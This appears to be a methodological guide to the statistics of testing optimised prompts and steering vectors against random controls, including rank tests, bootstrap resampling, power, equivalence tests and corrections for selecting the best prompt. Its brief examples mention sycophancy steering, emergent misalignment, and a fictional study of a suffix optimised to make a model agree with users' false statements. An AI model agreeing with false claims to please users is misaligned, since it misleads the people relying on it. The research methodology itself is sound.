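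A prompt optimised for one model can even seriously harm another's performance. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, Qwen3-8B scored 50.74 with the initial prompt, 52.28 with the prompt optimised for it, and 23.64 with a prompt optimised for Gemini. The 1.5-point gain could be luck, because the researchers chose from about a hundred candidates on the same data, but the 27-point loss is too large to explain that way. Across 11 models in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using a prompt optimised for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts that beat the seed on one model fell below it on another. The gains that Marchenko and Somov tested on two other models also did not carry over.

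Successful transfer is strong evidence that prompts do more than exploit peculiarities of the model they were found on. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), ten prompts found on a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved all six measures of diversity and novelty on two models of about 30 billion, tested with 95 held-out queries. Transfer alone can't show that the prompts' content was responsible, because any added instruction might make both models' answers more varied. The researcher therefore has to run the random control on the second model too.

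For soft prompts and steering vectors, a failed transfer is even weaker evidence. Their values are meaningful only relative to one model's internal representations, and they may not fit a model with a different width. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) moved soft prompts for recognising objects in images to another version of the same model, where they kept only part of their benefit. On 18 of 20 datasets, the original vectors still did better on the new model than a written description of them.

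## How many random draws, optimisation runs and test inputs are needed

A prompt that scores 60% on held-out inputs would probably score slightly more or less if the researcher repeated the test. Four things can change between repetitions:

| Source of variation | What changes | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Some sets of questions are easier than others | More inputs |
| Random control draws | Some random prompts do better than others | More random prompts |
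| Optimisation runs | Each search finds a different prompt | More complete searches |
| The model's own sampling | The same prompt and input produce different answers | More answers per input, or more inputs |

Adding more random draws, optimisation runs or test inputs does not make up for having too few of either of the others. Ten thousand test inputs give a very precise score for one random prompt, but another random prompt might score quite differently.

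What a study has to repeat depends on its claim. A researcher needs only one optimisation run to claim that a particular prompt works, because the prompt stays the same, but needs several to claim that an optimiser works, because the next run will find a different prompt. For example, the three GEPA runs by Lumer and colleagues had an average test gain of 0.107, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.171 if the runs are treated as a random sample. That interval is more than twice as wide as the interval for any one of the three prompts, even though it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks.

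Repeated answers to the same input usually help less than new inputs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. With n problems and k answers to each, the variance of a model's score is

(σ² + w/k) / n,

where σ² is the variance in success rate between problems and w is the average variance between answers to the same problem. Extra answers reduce only the second term. For the median model, even unlimited answers would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, because the models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five attempts. Most of the models ran at a low temperature of 0.3, and w would be larger at a higher one.

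Zhou and colleagues also show that treating all 495 answers as independent makes the interval about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about these 99 problems. It is safer to average the answers to each input first, then calculate the uncertainty across inputs.

### The rank test

The simplest way to compare one optimised prompt with random ones is to rank them:

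1. Choose the optimised prompt without using the test inputs.
2. Draw M random prompts of the same form.
3. Score all M + 1 prompts on the same test inputs, with the same number of answers per input.
4. Count the random prompts that score at least as well as the optimised one, and call this number b.

The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1).

If an optimised prompt were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in a ranking with M random draws. The p-value is the probability that it would rank at least as high by chance, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1). A study therefore needs at least 19 random draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

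Many researchers calculate b/M instead, which can give an impossible p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 draws, for example, b/M is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time (2 in 21). Using a percentile of the random draws as a threshold causes the same problem. Raj compared steering vectors with the 97.5th percentile of 20 random ones, but a vector with no real advantage would beat all 20 about 4.8% of the time, so the false positive rate can't be as low as 2.5%.

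Testing against several kinds of control requires more draws. Luo and colleagues wanted their steering vector to beat three kinds at the 0.01 level, and correcting for three tests multiplies the smallest p-value by three. They first used 100 draws of each kind, so the corrected value could not fall below 3/101, or 0.030. With 320 draws, the steering vector beat isotropic vectors at the 0.01 level (corrected p = 0.009) but not label-shuffled ones (corrected p = 0.016).

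A few extra draws can even make the test weaker, a problem that *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) examines. Suppose that 2% of random prompts are better than the optimised one. These are the chances of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less:

| Random draws | Most that may do as well | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 68% |
| 38 | 0 | 46% |
| 39 | 1 | 82% |
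| 99 | 4 | 95% |

With 38 draws, as with 19, a single random prompt that outperforms the optimised one makes the result non-significant at 0.05, and there are twice as many chances of drawing one. For a test at this level, 19, 39, 59 or 99 draws are better than a number in between.

A prompt can be better than the average random prompt and still fail the rank test. If the true scores of random prompts have a standard deviation of 8 points and the optimised prompt is 10 points above their average, about 11% of random prompts will beat it, so the p-value will settle near 0.11 however many draws the researcher adds. A comparison of averages would detect the 10-point gain. The researcher should decide in advance whether to claim that the prompt beats the average random prompt or nearly all of them.

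### When the ranks are not comparable

The rank test assumes exchangeability, which means that if optimisation added nothing, swapping the optimised prompt with any of the random ones would not change the probability of the results. The assumption fails if the researcher picked the optimised prompt from many candidates using the same scores that the test ranks, and this selection needs a separate correction.

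Exchangeability also fails if the two kinds of prompt differ in some other way or are tested under different conditions. If the random prompts are gibberish that lowers accuracy, a fluent prompt will rank first even if the search contributed nothing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the scores of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A researcher who tests the optimised prompt on one server and the controls on another could mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

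For label-shuffled steering vectors, exchangeability means that the two examples in each pair could equally well have had each other's labels. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors for two other behaviours in two models, and three of the four passed all their comparisons. None of the three still passed in a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10. In the usual definition, this lets one labelling of a pair be 1.1 times as likely as the other, or about 52% against 48%. A small departure from exchangeability could therefore have produced these passes.

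### What too few draws do

*GEMS* used only three random seeds to generate its random vectors. For the group of words linked to utilitarian arguments, the steering vector raised the probability on 44 of 50 prompts (88%), while the three random vectors did so on 35 (70%), 38 (76%) and 5 (10%). A study with only one random draw might have put the steering vector's advantage at 12 percentage points or at 78.

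More prompts would not have solved this problem, because each random vector has its own consistent effect. In a binomial test across the 50 prompts, all three random results differ significantly from 50%, one in the opposite direction from the other two.

*GEMS* tests its steering vectors against 50% in the same way. The vector for minimalism had a significant effect (35 of 50 prompts, p = 0.003), but one of the three random vectors scored 38 on the same words. With three draws, the rank test can't give a p-value below 0.25. The overall result is more convincing, because the three seeds averaged 44%, 50% and 51% across all six groups of words, compared with 77% for the steering vectors.

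In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only one random draw per setting. They edited selected weights in 21 models to change factual answers, such as which country a mountain range is in. The edits succeeded 30.82% of the time on average, compared with 3.13% for random edits of the same size to the same number of weight columns. They state that this comparison does not measure the uncertainty across repeated random controls, and call the single draw "a reference control, not a null distribution".

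One unlucky draw is unlikely to explain the gap between the averages, which cover about 3,000 combinations of model and setting. But for any one combination, a single draw can't give a p-value below 0.5, so the study can't show which models and settings the selected weights mattered in. The random edits were also at a disadvantage, because Cui and colleagues chose the edit strength from six values according to how well the real edits moved the target words, then used the same strength for the random edits.

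### Comparing prompts on the same inputs

Testing both prompts on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise, because some inputs are easier than others whichever prompt the model receives. Suppose the optimised prompt produces the target behaviour on 30% of inputs and a random prompt on 20%. With a separate set of n inputs for each prompt, the variance of the difference is

(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n = 0.37/n.

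With the same inputs for both, it depends only on the inputs where the outcomes differ. If 13% show the behaviour only under the optimised prompt and 3% only under the random one, the variance is

(0.13 + 0.03 − 0.10²) / n = 0.15/n.

Pairing therefore has the same effect here as using two and a half times as many inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that with pairing, one can detect differences several times smaller than without it.

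Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful, because it removes much of the variation between inputs and leaves the model's own randomness. When Kaplan compared versions of a model on the same questions at a temperature of 0.7, this randomness caused most of the remaining noise, and errors by the automatic judge caused only 2% to 16% of it.

To test paired results for significance, a researcher can randomly keep or reverse the sign of the difference between the two prompts on each input, recalculate the average difference, repeat this many times, and apply the formula for the rank test. This works because, if the prompts are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses such a test, which it describes as exact, so it does not rely on a large sample.

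With yes-or-no outcomes, at least six inputs must change in the same direction for a two-sided test to give a p-value below 0.05. If none change in the other direction, five changes give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, and six give 2/64, or 0.031. In the study of placebos for code repair, each comparison had only six to eight cases with different results. Even with eight, a seven-to-one split would have given a p-value of 0.07, so a comparison could have been significant only if all the differences were in the same direction.

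The sign-flip test compares two particular prompts. A significant result does not show that the optimised prompt would beat another random prompt.

Small samples also need suitable confidence intervals. If a random prompt never produces the behaviour on 50 inputs, the usual normal approximation gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, which is the range of true rates that the data do not rule out. Zhou and colleagues cite Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who advise against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

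### Resampling inputs, draws and runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. To compare an optimiser with random prompts, a researcher can resample at several levels:

1. Draw n inputs with replacement from the n test inputs, and use this sample for every prompt.
2. Draw R prompts with replacement from those that the R optimisation runs produced.
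3. Draw M prompts with replacement from the M random controls.
4. Calculate the difference between the two average scores.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

The researcher skips step 2 when the claim is about one optimised prompt. Paraphrases of the same question have to stay together in step 1. Kaplan tested six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and resampled the questions rather than the 180 paraphrases, because the paraphrases were not independent.

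Leaving out a level can change the conclusion. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an early language model, with 25 trained copies for each. They measured bias on 60 occupations, as a correlation that averaged 0.256 with one method and 0.192 with the other. When they resampled only the trained copies, which treats those 60 occupations as the only ones that matter, the p-value for the difference was 0.005. It was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

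The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs. With three, it underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average, and with one, it gives no variance. An interval based on the t distribution, like the one for GEPA above, accounts for the small number of runs but may be very wide. For the three random vectors in *GEMS* that scored 70%, 76% and 10%, the interval would extend from below 0% to above 100%.

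### A power calculation

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. With a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, a study has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan uses this rule to state how small a change each comparison could detect.

Suppose a researcher expects an optimiser to beat random prompts by 10 points on average. In a pilot study, the true scores of optimised prompts varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and those of random prompts with a standard deviation of 8. The variance from test inputs was 0.15/n, as in the paired example, which is 1,500/n in squared percentage points. The standard error SE is then given by

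SE² = 6²/R + 8²/M + 1,500/n.

This is slightly pessimistic, since averaging over many prompts would also reduce the last term.

| Optimisation runs (R) | Random draws (M) | Test inputs (n) | Answers needed | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 400 | 29.0 points |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 28.0 points |
| 1 | 20 | 300 | 6,300 | 18.6 points |
| 10 | 1 | 300 | 3,300 | 23.9 points |
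| 10 | 20 | 300 | 9,000 | 9.6 points |

Increasing the inputs from 200 to 10,000 hardly helps when there is only one prompt of each kind. The last design can detect the expected gain with fewer than half as many answers, but it requires ten complete searches. If that takes too many resources, the researcher can limit the claim to one optimised prompt. The first term then disappears, and 20 random draws and 300 inputs are enough to detect an advantage of 8.0 points over the average random prompt. The factor of 2.8 assumes that the variances are known, so a study with only ten runs should allow some margin.

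The number of inputs needed also depends on how mixed the answers are. With 30 questions and six paraphrases of each, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points when a model gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it 63% to 85% of the time, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

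*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates how many test items a comparison needs, with an option for outcomes that are correlated between models. Researchers still have to estimate the variances between random draws and between searches from a pilot study.

### Showing that two prompts do equally well

A study that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small, as with the soft prompts that had only three runs each. An equivalence test, which can support a claim that optimised and random prompts do equally well, has three steps:

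1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter. This is the margin.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the prompts.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 would show equivalence, while one from −4 to 5 would be inconclusive. An interval from 1 to 2 would show that the prompts differ, but by too little to matter.

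Showing that two prompts are equivalent usually takes more data than detecting a large difference between them. If two prompts are equal on average but give different outcomes on 16% of inputs, a paired test needs about 1,500 inputs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points. Detecting the 10-point difference in the earlier paired example would take about 120 inputs. An equivalence claim about random prompts in general also needs enough random draws to make the confidence interval narrow.

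Kaplan's results show why a claim of equivalence should state the conditions tested. He fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and measured how often it declined to seek extra resources or influence. The rate was 1.2 points lower than for a version trained only on correct advice (95% interval for the difference: −3.2 to 1.4). That interval lies well within the ±5-point margin Kaplan used for reference, although he had not fixed the margin before measuring. With reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points worse than the comparison model.

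Sometimes only a change in one direction matters. When Luo and colleagues steered DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy, they decided in advance that the rate at which it stated the correct fact when the user was already right could fall by at most 10 points. The rate rose by 3.1 points, with a one-sided 99% lower bound of −6.3, so the steering vector passed. But steering could still have lowered the rate by several points, and the vector would have failed with a stricter margin of 5 points.

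### Current guidance on error bars

An error bar is hard to interpret unless readers know which sources of variation it covers. The author checklist reproduced in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) requires authors to name those sources, such as the data split or the random starting point, and to explain how they calculated the bars. They must also state whether a bar shows a standard deviation (the spread of individual results) or a standard error (the uncertainty of the average). The checklist warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

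*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting standard errors with every score and, for comparisons, paired differences with standard errors. Related questions, such as several about the same passage, need clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of their results.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate for the wider population needs a wider interval. In an example in NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Keller and colleagues also recommend mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty together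 with each system's ability. These often give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions. A researcher could add terms for the random draws and the optimisation runs.

Most of this guidance concerns comparisons between models, where the prompt is part of the set-up. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is more relevant to control prompts because it treats the choice of prompt, judge and temperature as sources of error. According to Kaplan, it found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

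## Correcting for having picked the best prompt

Error bars and p-values for a single prompt are valid only if the researcher chose the prompt before seeing its score. If the researcher picked it because it scored best out of many, that score is too high.

Suppose N prompts are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest score exceeds the true rate by m standard errors, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If each prompt has a true rate of 50% and the researcher tests it on 100 inputs, the standard error is 5 points, so the best of 100 prompts will score about 62.5%.

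| Prompts (N) | Expected maximum (m) | Winner's average score, 100 inputs | Winner's average score, 400 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2% | 58.1% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts, but halving it takes four times as many inputs.

This bias also favours the system with more candidate prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated two systems whose prompts were all equally good, scored every prompt on the same 500 inputs, and compared each system's best score. The first system won 48% of the time when both had three prompts, and 94% of the time when it had 50 and the other had three.

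### How much of the winner's lead is real

When prompts differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, as in the earlier example of 160 random prompts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, express that part as a share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate. If true scores and measurement errors are independent and follow bell curves, with variances s² and e², the share is on average

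h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The rest of the lead is luck, and its expected size is

(1 − h²) · m · √(s² + e²).

In the example with 100 prompts and a standard error of 5 points, suppose the true rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then h² is one half, and the winner's measured lead averages 17.7 points, of which 8.9 are real. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same result in a general model of selection by noisy scores. Equally good candidates are the special case where h² is zero.

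Luck adds 12.5 points to the winner's score when all 100 prompts are equally good, but only 8.9 when they differ this much. So giving a random control as many candidates as the optimiser doesn't make the two winners' selection scores comparable. If the errors are equally large, luck adds more to the winner's score on the side whose candidates differ less in true quality.

The formula shrinks the winner's score towards the average candidate, not towards the seed prompt. This matters because most candidates may be worse than the seed. Hu and Tang studied Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one. Suppose the candidates are on average 3 points worse than the seed, and the winner scores 4 points better than the seed. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then 7 points. If h²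 is 0.3, its true lead is probably about 2 points, which leaves it about 1 point worse than the seed.

Estimating h² requires each candidate's result on each input. The disagreements between pairs of candidates give e², and subtracting e² from the variance of the candidates' scores gives s². To test the formula, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out inputs, then repeatedly split the inputs into a small set to choose the winner and the rest to measure its true lead. Across nine settings, the formula predicted the ratio of true to measured lead with an average error of 0.064. When they used 16 inputs to choose the winner, only 1% to 51% of its measured lead was real.

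The formula covers one round of selection on fresh inputs, whereas most optimisers reuse the same inputs for many rounds. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with 16 validation items on three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), classifying requests from bank customers (Banking77) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). These are the gains over the starting prompt, in percentage points:

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
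|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the formula's prediction.

Optimisers that keep a candidate only if it beats the current prompt add another bias. Suppose a candidate is truly 5 points worse and the standard error is also 5 points. It will appear better 16% of the time, and when it does, its score will be 7.6 points too high on average.

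### The Reality Check

Shrinkage estimates how much of the winner's gain is real, but it doesn't test whether the gain could be entirely due to luck. The economist Halbert White designed such a test for people who try many forecasting models on the same data. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, describes it for time series. For prompts scored on independent inputs, it has six steps:

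1. Score the seed prompt and all N candidates on the same n inputs, and calculate each candidate's gain over the seed.
2. Draw n inputs with replacement, and use this sample for every prompt.
3. Recalculate each candidate's gain on the sample, and subtract the gain observed in step 1.
4. Record the largest of these N centred gains.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. White suggests 500 or 1,000.
6. Compare the best gain from step 1 with the recorded values. The p-value is the share of them that are at least as large.

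Subtracting the observed gains makes every candidate as good as the seed on average, but keeps the noise in its score. The recorded values therefore estimate the null distribution of the best gain among N candidates. Their average is the gain expected from luck alone, and their 95th percentile is the gain needed for significance at the 0.05 level.

White applied the test to 3,654 models for predicting daily returns on the S&P 500, a US share index. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when treated as the only one he had tried. Allowing for the other models raised this to 0.367.

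Using the same sample for every prompt matters because similar prompts tend to be right and wrong on the same inputs. If all 100 candidates were copies of one prompt, picking the best would add no bias. Joint resampling would also show no bias, because all the copies would have the same gain in every sample. Resampling separately for each prompt would treat them as 100 unrelated prompts, and the gain needed to pass the test would be far too large.

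Most candidates fall between these extremes. If the errors in any two gains have a correlation of ρ, the gain expected from luck is √(1 − ρ) times its value for unrelated errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Some correlation is inevitable because every gain is measured against the same seed. In Hu and Tang's runs, 44% to 60% of the error variance was unique to each candidate, so the expected gain from luck would be 66% to 77% of its value for unrelated errors.

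The test can be too strict when many candidates are clearly worse than the seed, because centring treats them as if they were as good as the seed, so they can produce the largest gain. It is still easy to run alongside a search, because a researcher who fixes the resampled sets of inputs at the start only has to store the best gain so far and, for each resampled set, the largest centred gain so far.

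### A best gain smaller than luck would give

Marchenko and Somov applied the Reality Check to prompts for three classification tasks: detecting toxic comments that mention one of eight identity groups (CivilComments), detecting contradictions in ten genres of text (MultiNLI), and detecting toxic comments in six languages. Most of the prompts came from optimisers such as GEPA, APE and EvoPrompt. The others were 11 one-line edits of each seed prompt that only changed how strict it was. The researchers ran every prompt on Gemma 3 12B and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, in whichever group scored lowest. The gains are in percentage points:

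| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the seed | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain from luck | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 95th percentile of best gain from luck | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

Only MultiNLI passed. On CivilComments, luck alone produced a gain of at least 1.9 points in about three quarters of the samples. The prompts did change the model's behaviour, since 31 of the 36 significantly changed its accuracy on the class where it did worse (14 raised it and 17 lowered it). But the change was mostly a trade-off between missed toxic comments and false alarms. Without the division into groups, the best gain in balanced accuracy was 0.7 points, while luck would have given 0.8.

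The score also involves a second selection, because it is the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. Each group has only part of the test data, so its accuracy is noisier than accuracy on the whole test. On all three tasks, the gain expected from luck was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test. On CivilComments, the group that scored lowest remained the lowest in fewer than half of the resampled data sets.

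Scoring a prompt by its worst language can also hide a real gain. One GEPA prompt significantly raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the worst language under the seed, from 72.1% to 78.2%. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the worst language, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points. The one-line edits were a useful control here, because a prompt can catch more toxic comments just by flagging more comments overall. At nearly the same false-alarm rate, the GEPA prompt caught 85% of the toxic Amharic comments and the best edit caught 76%.

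Four prompts significantly improved the group that was worst under the seed. Marchenko and Somov then ran them unchanged on two other models:

| Prompt | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, toxicity in Amharic, first run | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, toxicity in Amharic, second run | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, MultiNLI | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA, MultiNLI | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

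None of the gains held on either of the other two models, where three of the four MultiNLI results were significant losses. If the original gains had been luck, the new results should have been close to zero, so the losses suggest that the prompts suited the particular errors of Gemma 3 12B. Passing the Reality Check is therefore evidence of a real gain on the model tested, but not on other models. Four prompts and two other models are too few to show how common such reversals are.

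Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks for a reported worst-group gain:

1. Measure accuracy on the whole test and on the worse of the two classes, before dividing the data into groups.
2. Repeat the comparison with randomly formed groups.
3. Report the number of prompts, the best gain expected from luck and its 95th percentile.
4. Report how often the worst group remains the worst when the inputs are resampled.
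5. Report the number of groups and the width of the confidence intervals, and see whether the finding holds with a different number.
6. Report the gain on the group that was worst under the seed, next to the gain in the minimum.
7. Run the prompt on a second model and report the difference.

The first six checks need no new answers from a model, and the seventh cost less than $2.50 per task. The second and fifth checks can make a large difference. When Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI test into ten random groups, the number of optimised prompts with significant gains fell from 17 to none, although the model's answers were the same. For a study that doesn't divide its data into groups, the third and seventh checks are the important ones.

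### Testing each prompt with Holm's correction

The Reality Check produces a result only for the best prompt. Holm's correction tests each prompt separately and limits the probability of one or more false positives. The researcher calculates a p-value for each of the N prompts and sorts them from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/N, the next at most 0.05/(N − 1), and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value that is too large and counts only the earlier ones as significant.

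With 36 prompts, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0014 for any result to be significant after Holm's correction. The rank test needs at least 719 random draws to produce a p-value that small. On MultiNLI, 13 of the 33 prompts had a 95% confidence interval for the worst-group gain that excluded zero, but only two of these gains were significant after the correction.

Holm's correction is valid however similar the prompts are, but it doesn't become less strict when they are similar. For 36 prompts with unrelated errors, Holm's correction and the Reality Check both require the best prompt to be about 3.0 standard errors above the seed in a one-sided test. For 36 copies of one prompt, the Reality Check requires only 1.6, while Holm's correction still requires 3.0.

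Neither method corrects the size of the gain. A winning prompt that passes either test still has an inflated score, so a significant result doesn't justify reporting that score as the expected benefit.

### Fresh data and cross-fitting

The simplest correction is to run the winning prompt and the seed prompt on fresh test data, but the sample has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that scoring both on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search used. But an error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

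When no fresh data are available, a researcher can use cross-fitting. They choose the winner on one half of the data and score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Marchenko and Somov used this method to test whether optimisers had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. When they used the same test data to pick the best discarded prompt and to compare it with the returned one, the results suggested an average loss of 2.1 points over 12 runs. With cross-fitting over 200 random splits, the difference was −0.1 points, so the apparent loss came from picking the best of several noisy scores.

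Correcting a bias usually makes an estimate more variable, so a correction isn't always worthwhile. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several methods on simulated experiments in which a company tests treatments and adopts the best. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were similar. The uncorrected score was best when they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, because luck then rarely decides the winner. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that is a difference of 40 percentage points, which few prompt comparisons show. Uncorrected scores from all the data were also best for deciding which treatment to adopt. A researcher can therefore pick a prompt by its uncorrected score and use a correction only to report how good it is.

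### Scoring the selection procedure with SIREN

SIREN, the reporting protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates the performance of a procedure for choosing prompts. It starts when the search has ended:

1. Fix a shortlist of prompts and set aside evaluation inputs that the search did not use.
2. Split these inputs at random into two halves.
3. Score the prompts on the first half and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
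4. Score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval without another search. It accounts for how each input can affect both the weights and the scores.

The weights vary smoothly because choosing a single winner is unstable when two prompts are almost tied. The winner changes from split to split, and the bootstrap does not fully capture this variation. In simulations, 95% intervals based on a single winner contained the true value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case. With smooth weights, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

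The smooth weights also change what the estimate means. In the main experiments, a prompt with score s received a weight proportional to eˢ, where s runs from 0 to 1. Two prompts that score 60% and 50% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. It estimates the average performance of a prompt picked at random with those probabilities, and will usually understate what the best prompt can do.

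On mathematics questions with random search, the ordinarily reported figure, the best prompt's score, was on average 3.06 points above SIREN's target, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.01 points of it. But when Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target that matched its own selection rule, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the 3-point gap therefore came from the two methods' different selection rules.

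### When each correction is enough

| Method | What it provides | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test data | An unbiased score for the chosen prompt | Whenever there are enough new inputs |
| Reality Check | A test of whether the best gain could be luck | All candidates have scores on the same inputs, and only the best one matters |
| Holm's correction | A list of prompts that beat the seed | There are few candidates, or the researcher wants to know which ones work |
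| Shrinkage | An estimate of the winner's true lead | The candidates come from one round of search, with a result for every input |
| SIREN | A score and confidence interval for a selection rule | The claim is about the rule, and the shortlist was fixed before evaluation |

All of these except fresh test data depend on a complete record of the candidates. Suppose a researcher tests 100 equally good prompts whose scores have unrelated errors, but keeps only ten of the results, including the winner's. The Reality Check and Holm's correction will both treat the winner as the best of ten, and the false positive rate will be about 40% instead of 5%. Shrinkage will also give the wrong estimate, because it needs the average and spread of all 100 scores.

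The record only has to include candidates scored on the inputs used for the correction. The optimisers in Marchenko and Somov's study tried many more prompts than the 36 in the CivilComments comparison, but on separate data, so 36 is the right number for that test. Similarly, SIREN is unaffected by prompts that the search dropped before evaluation began, but it is affected if the researcher removed prompts after seeing their evaluation scores.

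Even a complete record isn't enough if the optimiser wrote later prompts in response to scores on the same inputs. Different inputs could have led it to write different prompts, but the Reality Check resamples scores only for the prompts it did write. Other people's searches can cause the same problem. White notes that accounting for them requires their results too. A researcher who starts from a published prompt chosen on the same public benchmark will rarely have those results. Testing the final prompt on fresh data avoids all these problems.

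## A worked study from design to report

The study in this section is fictional, and so are its numbers. A researcher has used optimisation to find a 20-token suffix and claims that it makes a language model agree with users' false statements. In each input, the user makes one false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and asks for the model's opinion. The outcome is the share of inputs on which the model agrees with the user.

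### Decisions to make before the first run

The researcher collects 300 false statements and divides them by topic into 100 search inputs and 200 held-out inputs. Two people check that each statement is false, because even published test sets can contain items that don't belong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics in one such set and found that complying would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

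The user asks "Am I right?" in half of the inputs and "Am I wrong?" in the other half. A suffix that only made the model say "yes" would produce 100% agreement in one half and 0% in the other, so the researcher reports the halves separately. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) give a real example of a search that came close to a constant answer. They used GEPA to optimise the harness (the prompts, settings and code around a model) of a 14-billion-parameter model on a benchmark about ageing. The model's usual score with reasoning switched off was 20.3%. Two optimised harnesses raised this to 54.0% and 54.5%, but always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%. On one task, the model answered "yes" 94.6% of the time with one of these harnesses and 98.2% with the other.

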